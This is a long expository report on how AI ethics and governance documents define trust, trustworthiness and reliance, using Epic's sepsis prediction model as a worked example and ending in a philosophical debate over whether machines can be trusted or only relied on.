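# Trust in AI: how governance and ethics documents define it and put it into practice

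## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that deserves the trust people place in it. The phrase became a common goal of AI policy after 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Governments, companies and research institutes have since written their own guidelines, but they don't fully agree on what the phrase means. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) reviewed roughly 100 such documents and found no single principle that all of them link to trustworthiness. Guideline writers mostly treat trust as a means to an end. In their view, people won't use AI unless they trust it, and AI can't bring benefits unless people use it. Few warn that people can trust AI too much.

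"Trust" is a confusing term partly because it can mean an attitude people hold (trust), a quality of the thing they hold it towards (trustworthiness), or the act of depending on something (reliance). The three are easy to tell apart in a hospital ward.

### A hospital considers a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Doctors often recognise sepsis late, so software companies sell hospitals models that calculate each patient's risk from the medical record and alert staff when the risk looks high. One of the most widely used comes from Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital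 software. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes and triggers an alert when the score is above a set threshold. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to switch it on.

The evidence on Epic's sepsis prediction model is mixed. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an "area under the curve" of 76% to 83%, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 50%. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations and got 63%, as the university reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis at any later point in their stay.

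In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the old version on every measure at every site, with an area under the curve between 82% and 92%, but it also produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the site. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case arising in the next twelve hours. Epic says that 731 hospitals use this version.

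Should our hospital trust it? As it stands the question is too loose to answer.

### A trusts B to do X

Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The formula is Russell Hardin's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives it as the general case, since people rarely trust anyone with everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour you might trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. A minority of philosophers hold that "A trusts B" is more basic, because an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. That may be right about infants, but a statement of trust in software has to name the task, because any evidence about the software is evidence of how it does at some task.

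The dispute over the first version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much can depend on what a model is trusted to do. Epic built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset of each case from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded any alert that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. A model can deserve trust to identify sepsis that doctors have already noticed without deserving trust to warn them before they notice it, which is what hospitals are paying for.

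Trust also requires the possibility that something will go wrong. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another under risk and uncertainty about the other's intentions, though "intentions" is an awkward word for a sepsis model. A doctor who has confirmed a diagnosis does not need to trust the alarm that predicted it, because the uncertainty is gone. Nor is trust needed when nothing is at stake. When the four health systems moved to the new version of the model, the old one kept calculating scores silently in the background, where its errors put no one at risk.

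Most of the guidelines that Reinhardt read recommend transparency as a way to build trust, but overlook that a person who fully understood a system's inner workings would have less need to trust it. Monitoring raises a similar problem. If A trusts B to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, A seems to have stopped trusting B. Some precautions are compatible with trust, since a parent can lend a teenager the car, buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager.

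The puzzle is less serious for AI than it first appears. No hospital can know everything about how a model will behave on next month's patients, so some uncertainty remains however much it checks. Checks also tend to move trust from the tool to the people who did the checking. Reinhardt concedes that even someone who understood the system completely would still be trusting the people who develop and run it.

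### Trustworthiness, and plain reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted, which deserves trust for a given task whether or not anyone trusts it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, point out that policy documents such as the EU's guidelines address trustworthiness by setting conditions a system should meet, while researchers who study users address trust by asking when people trust a system. Achieving one does not ensure the other. Even when a system is trustworthy, people may have reasons not to trust it. Laux and colleagues note that people whose communities have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust signals of trustworthiness that everyone else accepts.

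Trust involves more than reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, without assuming anything about its motives or obligations. The philosopher Katherine Hawley gives the example of relying on a shelf to hold up a vase. If the shelf gives way, you may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. If a friend promised to hold the vase and then wandered off, feeling betrayed would make sense. Hawley describes trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, still reports this as the widely accepted view. What the extra factor is, and whether software could ever supply it, are disputed.

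Researchers who run experiments on people and AI distinguish trust from reliance slightly differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines trust as the user's subjective impression of a system and reliance as behaviour, which an experimenter can observe case by case as the user accepts or rejects the system's advice. Trust and reliance do not always match, because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

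The University of Michigan's hospital looks like a case of this. Its researchers published their poor results for the first version in 2021. According to Wong and colleagues, that version was still triggering the hospital's sepsis alerts when the new one replaced it in late 2024. The team would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side before choosing, but could not because all four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Doctors at the Michigan hospital worked with the old alerts whatever they thought of them.

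Reliance, like trust, can be well or badly founded. Justified reliance means depending on a system for a task because good evidence shows that it performs that task well enough. People who think all talk of trusting machines is confused can still ask whether a hospital is justified in relying on one.

### Four combinations

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, based its policy on this point in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). The table below shows the four possible combinations. The CDEI named three of them, and this report adds the fourth, well-founded distrust.

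| | The tool deserves trust | The tool does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff trust it** | *Justified trust.* Staff act on good alerts and treat patients sooner. | *Misplaced trust.* Staff follow bad alerts, or take silence as an all-clear. The cost is preventable harm. |
| **Staff do not trust it** | *Unjustified mistrust.* Staff dismiss good alerts. The cost is the benefit they forgo. | *Well-founded distrust.* The hospital tests the tool, finds it wanting and leaves it off. Nobody has made a mistake, though the hospital still has no alarm. |

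CDEI describes the result of unjustified mistrust as an opportunity cost, because people miss out on a good technology they could have used. That description is too mild for medicine, where Haritz and colleagues observe that rejecting a sound system can itself cause harm. If an hour's delay raises the risk of death, for example, leaving a correct alert unread can make the patient more likely to die.

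The table also oversimplifies, because trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. For Laux and colleagues, trust is justified when its degree matches the degree of trustworthiness, a match usually called calibration. For example, when the second version of Epic's model has its threshold set to catch 60% of cases, a doctor who treats an alert as a reason to check on the patient trusts the tool about the right amount. But a doctor who treats the absence of an alert as proof of health trusts it far too much, because four in ten sepsis cases will not trigger an alert in time. Even the 60% figure overstates the tool's performance, because the tool cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of the patients who developed sepsis from the calculation.

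The bottom row groups together people in different states of mind, because distrust is more than the absence of trust. A nurse on her first shift who has never heard of the alarm neither trusts nor distrusts it, while a colleague who has seen it give false alarms for a year distrusts it and will be much harder to win over.

Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. Some doctors trust whatever their hospital installs, and when the hospital happens to install a good tool, their trust falls in the top left-hand box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call this trust "well-grounded", because the tool is trustworthy, and would reserve "justified" for trust that is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. By that standard, justified trust can still be misplaced, as when a hospital trusts a tool because of an honest and careful study and the tool then fails on the hospital's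 patients. CDEI's definition requires only that trust and trustworthiness coincide, but its practical programme also aims to give people evidence so that they don't have to guess what to trust.

### Who trusts whom

In the hospital, B could be any of several parties. A doctor may trust the model to flag the right patients, the vendor to report its accuracy honestly, and the hospital to have tested it on local cases before using it. Trust in the hospital's testing is often misplaced, because, as Wong and colleagues remark, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them themselves. The patient may never learn that the model exists, and trusts the doctor and the hospital. Members of the public, who could become patients, trust a regulator to keep bad tools out of hospitals.

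Policy documents are often vague about which of these relations they refer to. Reinhardt found that some guidelines aim for the trust of society as a whole and others for the trust of customers, while a few mention employees or clinicians. The things to be trusted vary as much, and include the technology, its designers and the research community. The EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined roles for the provider of a system, its user, its distributor and several public authorities. Laux and colleagues noticed that it had no role for the person the system makes a prediction about, who in our case is the patient.

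One response is that trust in AI was always trust in people. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) proposes treating it as trust in the relationships that connect the user, through the system, with developers, deployers and lawmakers. Some clinicians already think this way. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who worked with another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). One said that applying the tool meant applying "the judgment of the creators of that tool".

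The model still matters, though this view is attractive. An honest vendor can sell a weak model, and a hospital can install a good model on a ward that has no staff to answer its alerts. Trust in the vendor, the model and the ward therefore requires separate evidence for each.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what institutions do about that evidence is assurance, audit or accountability. Assurance is the work of gathering, evaluating and communicating evidence about whether a system is trustworthy. An audit is one way of providing assurance. It checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. This obligation holds between people or organisations, so in our example it falls on the vendor and the hospital, not the software.

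The evidence can come from examining the system before release or from its track record in real use. Examining it before release means testing it on past cases and reviewing how its makers built it. In many industries the law requires this through a conformity assessment, in which a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A track record is the observed history of the system's successes and failures. For the first version of Epic's model, the vendor's figure of 76% to 83% was evidence from examination before release, while Michigan's 63% was evidence from the track record, drawn from patients the model had scored in a working hospital.

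Neither a label given before release nor a track record is enough on its own. Laux and colleagues think it futile to label a complex AI system trustworthy before it reaches the market, because in their view institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated controls, communication and accountability. A track record, however, requires using the system on patients first, and it can also leave out what people most want to know. For example, the study of 227,091 encounters measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, but its design could not show whether fewer patients died.

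The clinicians who used TREWS relied both on having watched the tool work with different kinds of patient and on other sources they valued, namely validation studies and the word of colleagues. An emergency physician wanted to know which population the developers had built the tool on, and whether the population they tested it on resembled the department's own patients. Henry and colleagues also asked what it would take for clinicians to act on an alert before the patient showed any symptoms, when they would be most exposed if the tool were wrong. Some clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial, and others suggested seeing for themselves a case in which staff dismissed the alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

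## Trustworthiness as a list of required properties

The clinicians who used TREWS wanted evidence about one tool and about patients like their own. Policy documents, however, have to cover every kind of AI, so they usually define trustworthiness by listing properties that any system should have, such as safety, fairness and transparency. A list is practical because an organisation can turn it into a questionnaire, but the documents say little about who should choose the properties or decide whether a given system has them.

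### The European guidelines

The 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft of their *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) for public consultation in December 2018. They received more than 500 comments and presented the final text the following April. The glossary defines trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, as a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or as a combination of the two.

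Holding these beliefs does not always make someone willing to rely on a system. A doctor can believe that a sepsis alarm is competent and predictable and still be unwilling to base a patient's treatment on it. The four beliefs also fit people better than software. A company can have integrity, but it is hard to say what integrity would mean for a score from 0 to 100. The experts recognize this difficulty in the glossary, where they remark that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines. They add that they want people to be able to trust the system, everyone involved in its life cycle, and the processes those people follow.

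For trustworthiness the group starts afresh. Trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, it is ethical, and it is robust, both technically and in its social setting. The group then sets out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system
- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy, security and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
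- privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of the data as well as access to it
- transparency, meaning that people can trace how a system reached a decision, get an explanation suited to them and know that they are dealing with AI
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being, extending to future generations and other living beings
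- accountability, which includes auditability and redress

Only some of these requirements relate to the glossary's definition of trust. Robustness corresponds to competence and predictability, and one could read well-being as a kind of benevolence. Data governance and access for people with disabilities have no counterpart in the definition. The group derived its requirements from fundamental rights and ethical principles, not from an analysis of trust.

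Developers and deployers (organisations that put a system to use) judge for themselves whether they meet the requirements, even though they are the ones seeking people's trust. The group tested a questionnaire for this purpose in 2019 and published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The guidelines are still voluntary, although the EU has since passed the AI Act, a binding law that covers some of the same topics.

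### How other bodies define it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. The five principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. This list is close to the European one but groups the items under fewer headings. In a 2024 revision, governments added explicit references to misinformation and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override or shut down a system that threatens undue harm.

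In the United States the main reference is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI. NIST describes trustworthy systems as "valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable", as well as protective of privacy and fair, with harmful bias under control. This list largely overlaps with the European one but has no heading for lawfulness, human oversight or the environment.

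NIST is revising its framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A year earlier, the OECD's members, including the United States, were adding language on misinformation and the environment to the OECD's list. The lists reflect their writers' values, which can shift when governments change, and neither revision followed from a discovery about what makes AI deserve trust.

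A 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which write technical standards for industry worldwide, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It names characteristics that may matter, such as reliability and security, but sets no fixed list; which ones apply depends on the product and its setting.

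The ISO/IEC definition makes evidence part of trustworthiness. Under it, a sepsis alarm that finds sick patients would not be trustworthy if nobody could verify its performance, although on the usual view it would still deserve trust for that task. The definition also depends on what people expect, so if patients expect little of a tool, a poor one can meet their expectations.

Japan's government published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019 as a voluntary guide for Japanese companies. According to *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), the principles are part of a national plan called Society 5.0, which aims at a "sustainable human-centric society". An expert group published non-binding guidelines in 2022 on how companies should apply them. The Japanese documents list grounds on which AI must not discriminate, such as race, gender, nationality, age, political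 beliefs and religion. They are less demanding about explanations, which companies should give case by case. The Social Principles also have headings for education and fair competition, which the European list lacks.

Japan is a close American ally, so its agreement with Western governments is weak evidence of a worldwide consensus. China is a stronger test. *Trust in artificial intelligence* compares American, Chinese and EU policy documents and finds that governments in all three places share a view of how people come to trust AI, despite their different institutions. All three also present AI's risks as manageable.

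| Source | What makes AI trustworthy | Who trusts what | Who decides whether a system qualifies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Three components and seven requirements | Users and society trust the system and the people and processes behind it | Developers and deployers, by self-assessment | Voluntary; final text from 2019, questionnaire from 2020 |
| OECD | Five principles | The public trusts AI and the organisations that build and run it | Governments and organisations, each for itself | Not legally binding; current text from 2024 |
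| NIST | Seven characteristics | The public trusts AI systems | The organisation that builds or uses the system | Voluntary; revision in progress |
| ISO/IEC | Verifiably meeting stakeholders' expectations | Stakeholders trust a product, service or organisation | Whoever does the verifying; the definition names nobody | Vocabulary from 2022 |
| Japan's Social Principles | Principles for a human-centred society | The public trusts AI technology | Companies, by their own judgement | Voluntary; text from 2019 |

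The five sources agree more about the properties than about who should check for them. None requires an outsider to confirm that a system has them before its maker calls it trustworthy.

### Who is to trust whom

The "who trusts what" column in the table involves some guesswork, and critics noticed the problem before the European group had finished. Early in 2019, Loi responded to the group's draft in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, writing on behalf of a group of Swiss researchers and AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies automated decision-making. Loi called the draft "very vague on who is to trust" and on who or what they should trust. This vagueness leaves it unclear whether the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy, and whether the same recommendations suit both the engineers who maintain a system and the people who use it.

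The final text includes both trust in the AI and trust in the people behind it. That is reasonable, but it does not show which requirement protects which relationship. Reinhardt makes the same complaint about guidelines in general, saying that their writers lump together trust in people, institutions and technology.

Loi also asked when a system stops being the one that people decided to trust. Developers often update AI systems, and retraining a model on new data can change its behaviour. Our hospital would soon face this question in practice. Each hospital can tune Epic's newer model on its own patients, so two hospitals that bought the same product may be running different models. A questionnaire completed for one model is weak evidence about the other.

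Loi also asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical". The European group never gave a clear answer. It defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and its seven requirements would be the same without the word "trustworthy". The word may still be politically useful, since it suggests a benefit, public trust, that "ethical" doesn't.

### What surveys of the documents found

Reinhardt, one of several researchers who have read these documents in bulk, drew the sample of roughly 100 from five earlier overviews and added documents they had missed. Besides the lack of a common principle, Reinhardt noticed that the writers rarely treat it as relevant who developed a system, who financed it, under what conditions people worked on it, or whether an army could use it. Most of us would ask at least some of those questions before trusting a stranger's product. The sample leans towards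 English and other languages in Latin script, so it may under-represent other traditions.

Toney-Wails and colleagues appear to have found more agreement than Reinhardt did. They hand-coded ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and six terms came up in all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The difference is partly due to sampling. All five governments adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and the researchers selected documents that discussed ethical or trustworthy AI at some length. Reinhardt's sample was ten times larger and included documents from companies and research institutes. Reinhardt also looked specifically for principles that the writers linked to trust.

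Governments can also use the same term to ask for different things. In Canada, fairness means procedural fairness, which entitles an applicant to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing and reasons. The Canadian texts do not mention discrimination, which is central to fairness in the other four countries. All five governments want explanations, but they differ on who should get them. Australia includes the public, Britain includes staff and auditors, and only Japan does not expect a company to explain a decision to the person it affects. Toney-Wails and colleagues consider such differences nuanced and think governments could overcome them. That may be too optimistic about fairness, because Canada and Japan could each satisfy their own definition without satisfying the other's.

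The same study compared the policy documents with 322,209 research papers from 2010 to 2021. The team used a classifier to find 2.3 million AI papers in a database of 184 million documents, then kept those with a trustworthiness term in the title or abstract. The terms came mostly from NIST's list. Accountability is one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents but the rarest in the research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, while reliability appeared in 14,812.

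Counts like these exaggerate the amount of research on trustworthy AI. When the team read the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 for each of 13 terms, nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" in a neural network. About a third of the reliability papers were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. But papers that use a term in another sense can only inflate its count, so they do not explain why accountability scored so low. Most of the accountability papers also discussed the concept without proposing a way to achieve it. Governments have therefore put great weight on accountability even though researchers had produced few methods for achieving it, at least up to 2021.

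AI ethics researchers have other priorities. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from the field's two main conferences. Of the 235 that used the word "trustworthiness", they kept the 43 that did something with the concept, such as measuring or modelling it. They grouped these papers' conceptions of trustworthiness into seven themes, including transparency, auditing and compliance, people's tendency to treat AI as human, and justified reliance on a system's technical performance. Of the characteristics in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, transparency came up in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in three each.

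That is almost the reverse of the order in the general literature, perhaps partly because one of the conferences chosen was the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Still, strikingly few of these authors connect trustworthiness with safety, which the European group, NIST and ISO/IEC all include.

More worryingly, Mehrotra and colleagues found that 34 of the 43 papers made no explicit attempt to verify or validate trustworthiness, meaning to confirm in a test or in real use that a system has the property in question. The other nine all worked in controlled settings, and their most common method was a survey of people. Surveys can measure whether users trust a system, but they can't establish that it deserves their trust. According to the reviewers, many researchers across the field confuse the two, measuring how far people trust a system and reporting the result as its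 trustworthiness.

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among the heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of trust to conflicting worldviews. Technocrats treat trust as something to measure. On the relational view, it depends on agency and a social contract. Critical thinkers set trust against power, and pragmatists look to "pedestrian verification", which seems to mean everyday checking. "Trust" then works as what sociologists call a boundary object, something that several groups can use together while each understands it differently.

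Conversations at one university cannot show how common each worldview is, but the idea fits the other surveys well. Five governments can endorse "fairness" because they don't have to agree on what it means. NIST's characteristics look technocratic, while AlgorithmWatch's questions mostly reflect the relational and critical views. If the paper is right, more drafting will not produce an agreed definition, and people who use the phrase will have to say which sense they mean.

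### Does the list hold everything good?

Reinhardt argues that guideline writers use "trustworthiness" as an umbrella term for whatever is good. They seem to expect AI to live up to every principle that people think they should follow themselves but often don't, such as justice and the protection of human rights. Trustworthy AI becomes an intellectual "land of plenty" where all good things are available at once. Reinhardt says this makes the term a buzzword that researchers cannot use.

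The sepsis alarm shows where this objection succeeds. Suppose the hospital learns that the alarm runs in a data centre powered by coal. The hospital may then have a good reason to object to the alarm, but not to doubt that it can find patients with sepsis. If trust is a relation in which A trusts B to do X, a property matters for trustworthiness only if it bears on X. The European group put environmental well-being on its list because it wanted AI to be good in general, which is a different aim from making AI that deserves a doctor's trust.

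A defender of the long list could reply that the doctor is only one of several trustors, each with a different concern. Patients want their records kept private, managers want hackers kept out, and citizens may want technology that treats people fairly and does not damage the environment. On this reading, the list is long because it merges several shorter lists, each for a different trustor and task. This is its best defence, though it would be more convincing if the guidelines had kept the shorter lists separate.

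Reinhardt's claim that nobody can apply the term in practice is too strong, since organisations can fill in the European questionnaire. They have difficulty reaching an overall judgement from the answers. As Mehrotra and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth about how much a given accuracy or explainability score contributes to trustworthiness, so nobody can add the scores up without first deciding how much each should count.

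### Transparency against privacy

Deciding how much each item counts is hardest when two items conflict. Reinhardt's example is transparency and privacy, which we cannot have together, "at least not with regard to the same entity". That qualification matters because much of the conflict disappears once someone specifies what should be open and what should stay private. A hospital can publish how accurate its sepsis alarm is by sex or age without releasing anyone's medical record. A vendor can explain how its model calculates risk without revealing whose data trained it.

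The European draft instructed developers to keep track of all the data they feed to a system and to document its decisions so that others could trace them. Loi noticed that this may conflict with the privacy of the people those decisions affect. If the sepsis alarm misses a patient who then dies, an investigator needs that patient's scores and the test results behind them to find out why, and will probably want to compare them with other patients' records. A fuller log would help the investigator, but a leak would then expose more about the patients. The hospital has to decide what to keep, for how long and who may see it, and the seven requirements are not ranked in any order of priority that could guide it.

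Of the five governments that Toney-Wails and colleagues studied, only the United States and Canada acknowledge this tension. Canada also hints at a way to resolve it, in which openness is the default but gives way when it would expose someone's personal data. It promises to be as open as it can with source code and training data, "all while protecting personal information, system integration, and national security and defence".

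Conflicts can also arise within a single item. The European draft called for an even distribution of AI's "positives and negatives", and Loi asked what that would mean for a system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. It could mean that men and women have the same chance of release, or that men and women who would not reoffend have the same chance of release. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would reoffend. If the system predicted perfectly, the prison would release 50 men and 80 women. This is fair in the second sense, because everyone who would not reoffend is released, but unfair in the first, because women are much more likely to be released. To equalise the release rates, the prison would have to hold some women who would not reoffend or release some men who would, and a list that only requires "fairness" does not settle whether it should.

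### Letting context set the weights

Reinhardt mentions three possible solutions without choosing between them: shortening the list, putting its items in a strict order, or questioning whether trustworthiness is the right notion for AI at all. A strict order looks unworkable. If privacy always came before transparency, however small the gain in privacy, the hospital could hardly keep a log of its alarm's decisions.

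The alternative is to keep the list broad and let each use of AI determine how much each item counts. A film recommendation needs less explanation than a sepsis alert, and a model that helps run a power grid needs more resilience than either. NIST takes this approach, calling for "balancing tradeoffs among the trustworthiness characteristics" and accepting that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently. But it rejects some combinations, such as a system that is highly secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque. In April 2026, NIST announced plans for a version of its guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, which would adapt the general list to one setting.

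Even Loi finds it understandable that the European group did not commit to one ethical framework, since any rule for resolving conflicts would be more controversial than a list of principles. Loi's complaint was that the draft had no procedure for assigning the weights or settling disagreements about them. So both sides agree that the weights should vary with context, but they disagree about whether someone has to set them openly.

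Canada shows that a government can publish a rule for how much each property counts in different contexts, before an agency knows which weighting would suit it. Its directive on automated decisions, which applies to federal agencies, sorts systems into four levels, from those whose effects are brief and reversible to those whose effects are permanent. At the lowest level, an agency does not have to tell people that it is using the system and can give them a less detailed explanation. At the top two levels, a human must be able to intervene.

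Without such a rule, an organisation can look at what its system does well and then decide that those properties matter most. Reinhardt calls this cherry-picking, and warns that users will not know which parts of the list a developer applied and which it ignored. Mehrotra and colleagues find that researchers seldom ask who defines the criteria or whose harms count. Those questions also apply to the European group, in which 24 of the 52 members represented business and five represented civil society, by AlgorithmWatch's count.

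In its final text, the group partly addresses the criticism of the draft. It asks developers to identify, document and answer for the trade-offs they make, and not to proceed with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Outsiders can then dispute specific trade-offs if they get to see the documentation, but developers still decide which trade-offs to make.

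## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

The European guidelines call for people to trust AI systems as well as the developers who make the trade-offs. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, objected to this as soon as the final text came out. He wrote in a newspaper that the idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces the passage, along with his remark that the guidelines were still the best in the world on their subject.

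If machines can only be relied on, not trusted, then engineers cannot build the trustworthy AI that guidelines call for, and the guidelines would do better to require reliable software and trustworthy companies. Whether this objection holds depends on what trust involves beyond reliance.

### What trust adds to reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone means relying on their good will. She imagines a shop after someone has poisoned the food on its shelves. Customers who keep buying because they expect security guards to frighten off poisoners, or the shopkeeper to protect the shop's profits, are only relying on them. They trust the shopkeeper if they also think the shopkeeper wants them to come to no harm. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day,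 but not let down by him. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

A sepsis alarm can't wish a patient well or ill, so nobody can trust it in this sense. It also lacks the discretion that Baier thinks trust usually involves. On Baier's analysis, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some freedom to judge how to look after it. That freedom has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped them. Within those limits, a nurse entrusted with a patient may act on a rash that nobody asked about, but the alarm only calculates the score it was built to calculate.

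Russell Hardin, who supplied the formula "A trusts B to do X", set a lower bar for trust than good will. A hospital can trust a vendor if the vendor's own interests include the hospital's, for instance because the vendor wants to keep the hospital as a customer. Patients are in a weaker position because they have no contract to cancel. The sepsis alarm has no interests, so it cannot meet Hardin's condition.

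On Katherine Hawley's account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust differs from reliance because the trustee has made a commitment, and the trustee's motives don't matter. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and you have got used to eating the leftovers. You rely on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities, but if nothing is left one day, you can't complain of betrayal, because nobody promised you lunch. By this test, a vendor that has made commitments to its customers can be trusted to keep them whether or not it cares about the customers, but the alarm itself has made no commitments and can only be relied on.

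*O'Neill 1*, a case study from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), points out that Onora O'Neill asks when trust is well placed rather than what trust is. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on auditing, O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, which takes evidence of the other party's honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Opinion polls don't provide that evidence. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but such figures don't show whether to believe a particular doctor. Popularity isn't sufficient evidence either. O'Neill responds to the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong by saying that "they jolly well can". The hundreds of hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model can be wrong too.

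A sepsis alarm can be competent and reliable, which meets part of O'Neill's standard. The standard also requires honesty, which applies to the vendor, because the vendor tells hospitals how well the alarm's scores predict sepsis.

| Account | What the trustee needs | Could the sepsis alarm have it? | Who else could? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | Good will towards the trustor | No | Doctors, nurses, the vendor's staff |
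| Hardin | Interests that include the trustor's | No | A vendor that wants to keep its customer |
| Hawley | A commitment to do the task | No | A vendor that has signed a contract, a doctor who has taken on a patient |
| O'Neill | Honesty, reliability, competence and suitable motivation | Reliability and competence only | The vendor, the hospital, a regulator |

### The category-mistake argument

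Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses theories like these to argue against the whole vocabulary of trustworthy AI. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject the argument but set out its usual form clearly:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or good will, or keeps moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
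2. AI systems have no motivations, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

A doctor who means patients harm is untrustworthy, but an alarm can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Even an excellent alarm therefore can't deserve trust, and Ryan counts all trust in AI as misplaced.

Neither side of this exchange disputes premise 2 for existing systems. Ryan argues that programmers can make software imitate an emotional reaction, but the software's decisions don't matter to it. It can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and it can't appropriately be blamed. Zanotti and colleagues assume the same. Ryan discusses only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. Language models that handle many kinds of task have since blurred that line, but a wider range of tasks doesn't give a system what Ryan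 requires unless things can matter to it or it can answer for what it does.

The argument depends mainly on premise 1. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) likewise traces the objection to a premise that trust requires a human quality that technologies lack. Ryan supports this premise mainly by distinguishing betrayal from disappointment. When an elevator is out of order, or a dog left alone tears up the couch, we are disappointed, but it would be strange to feel betrayed.

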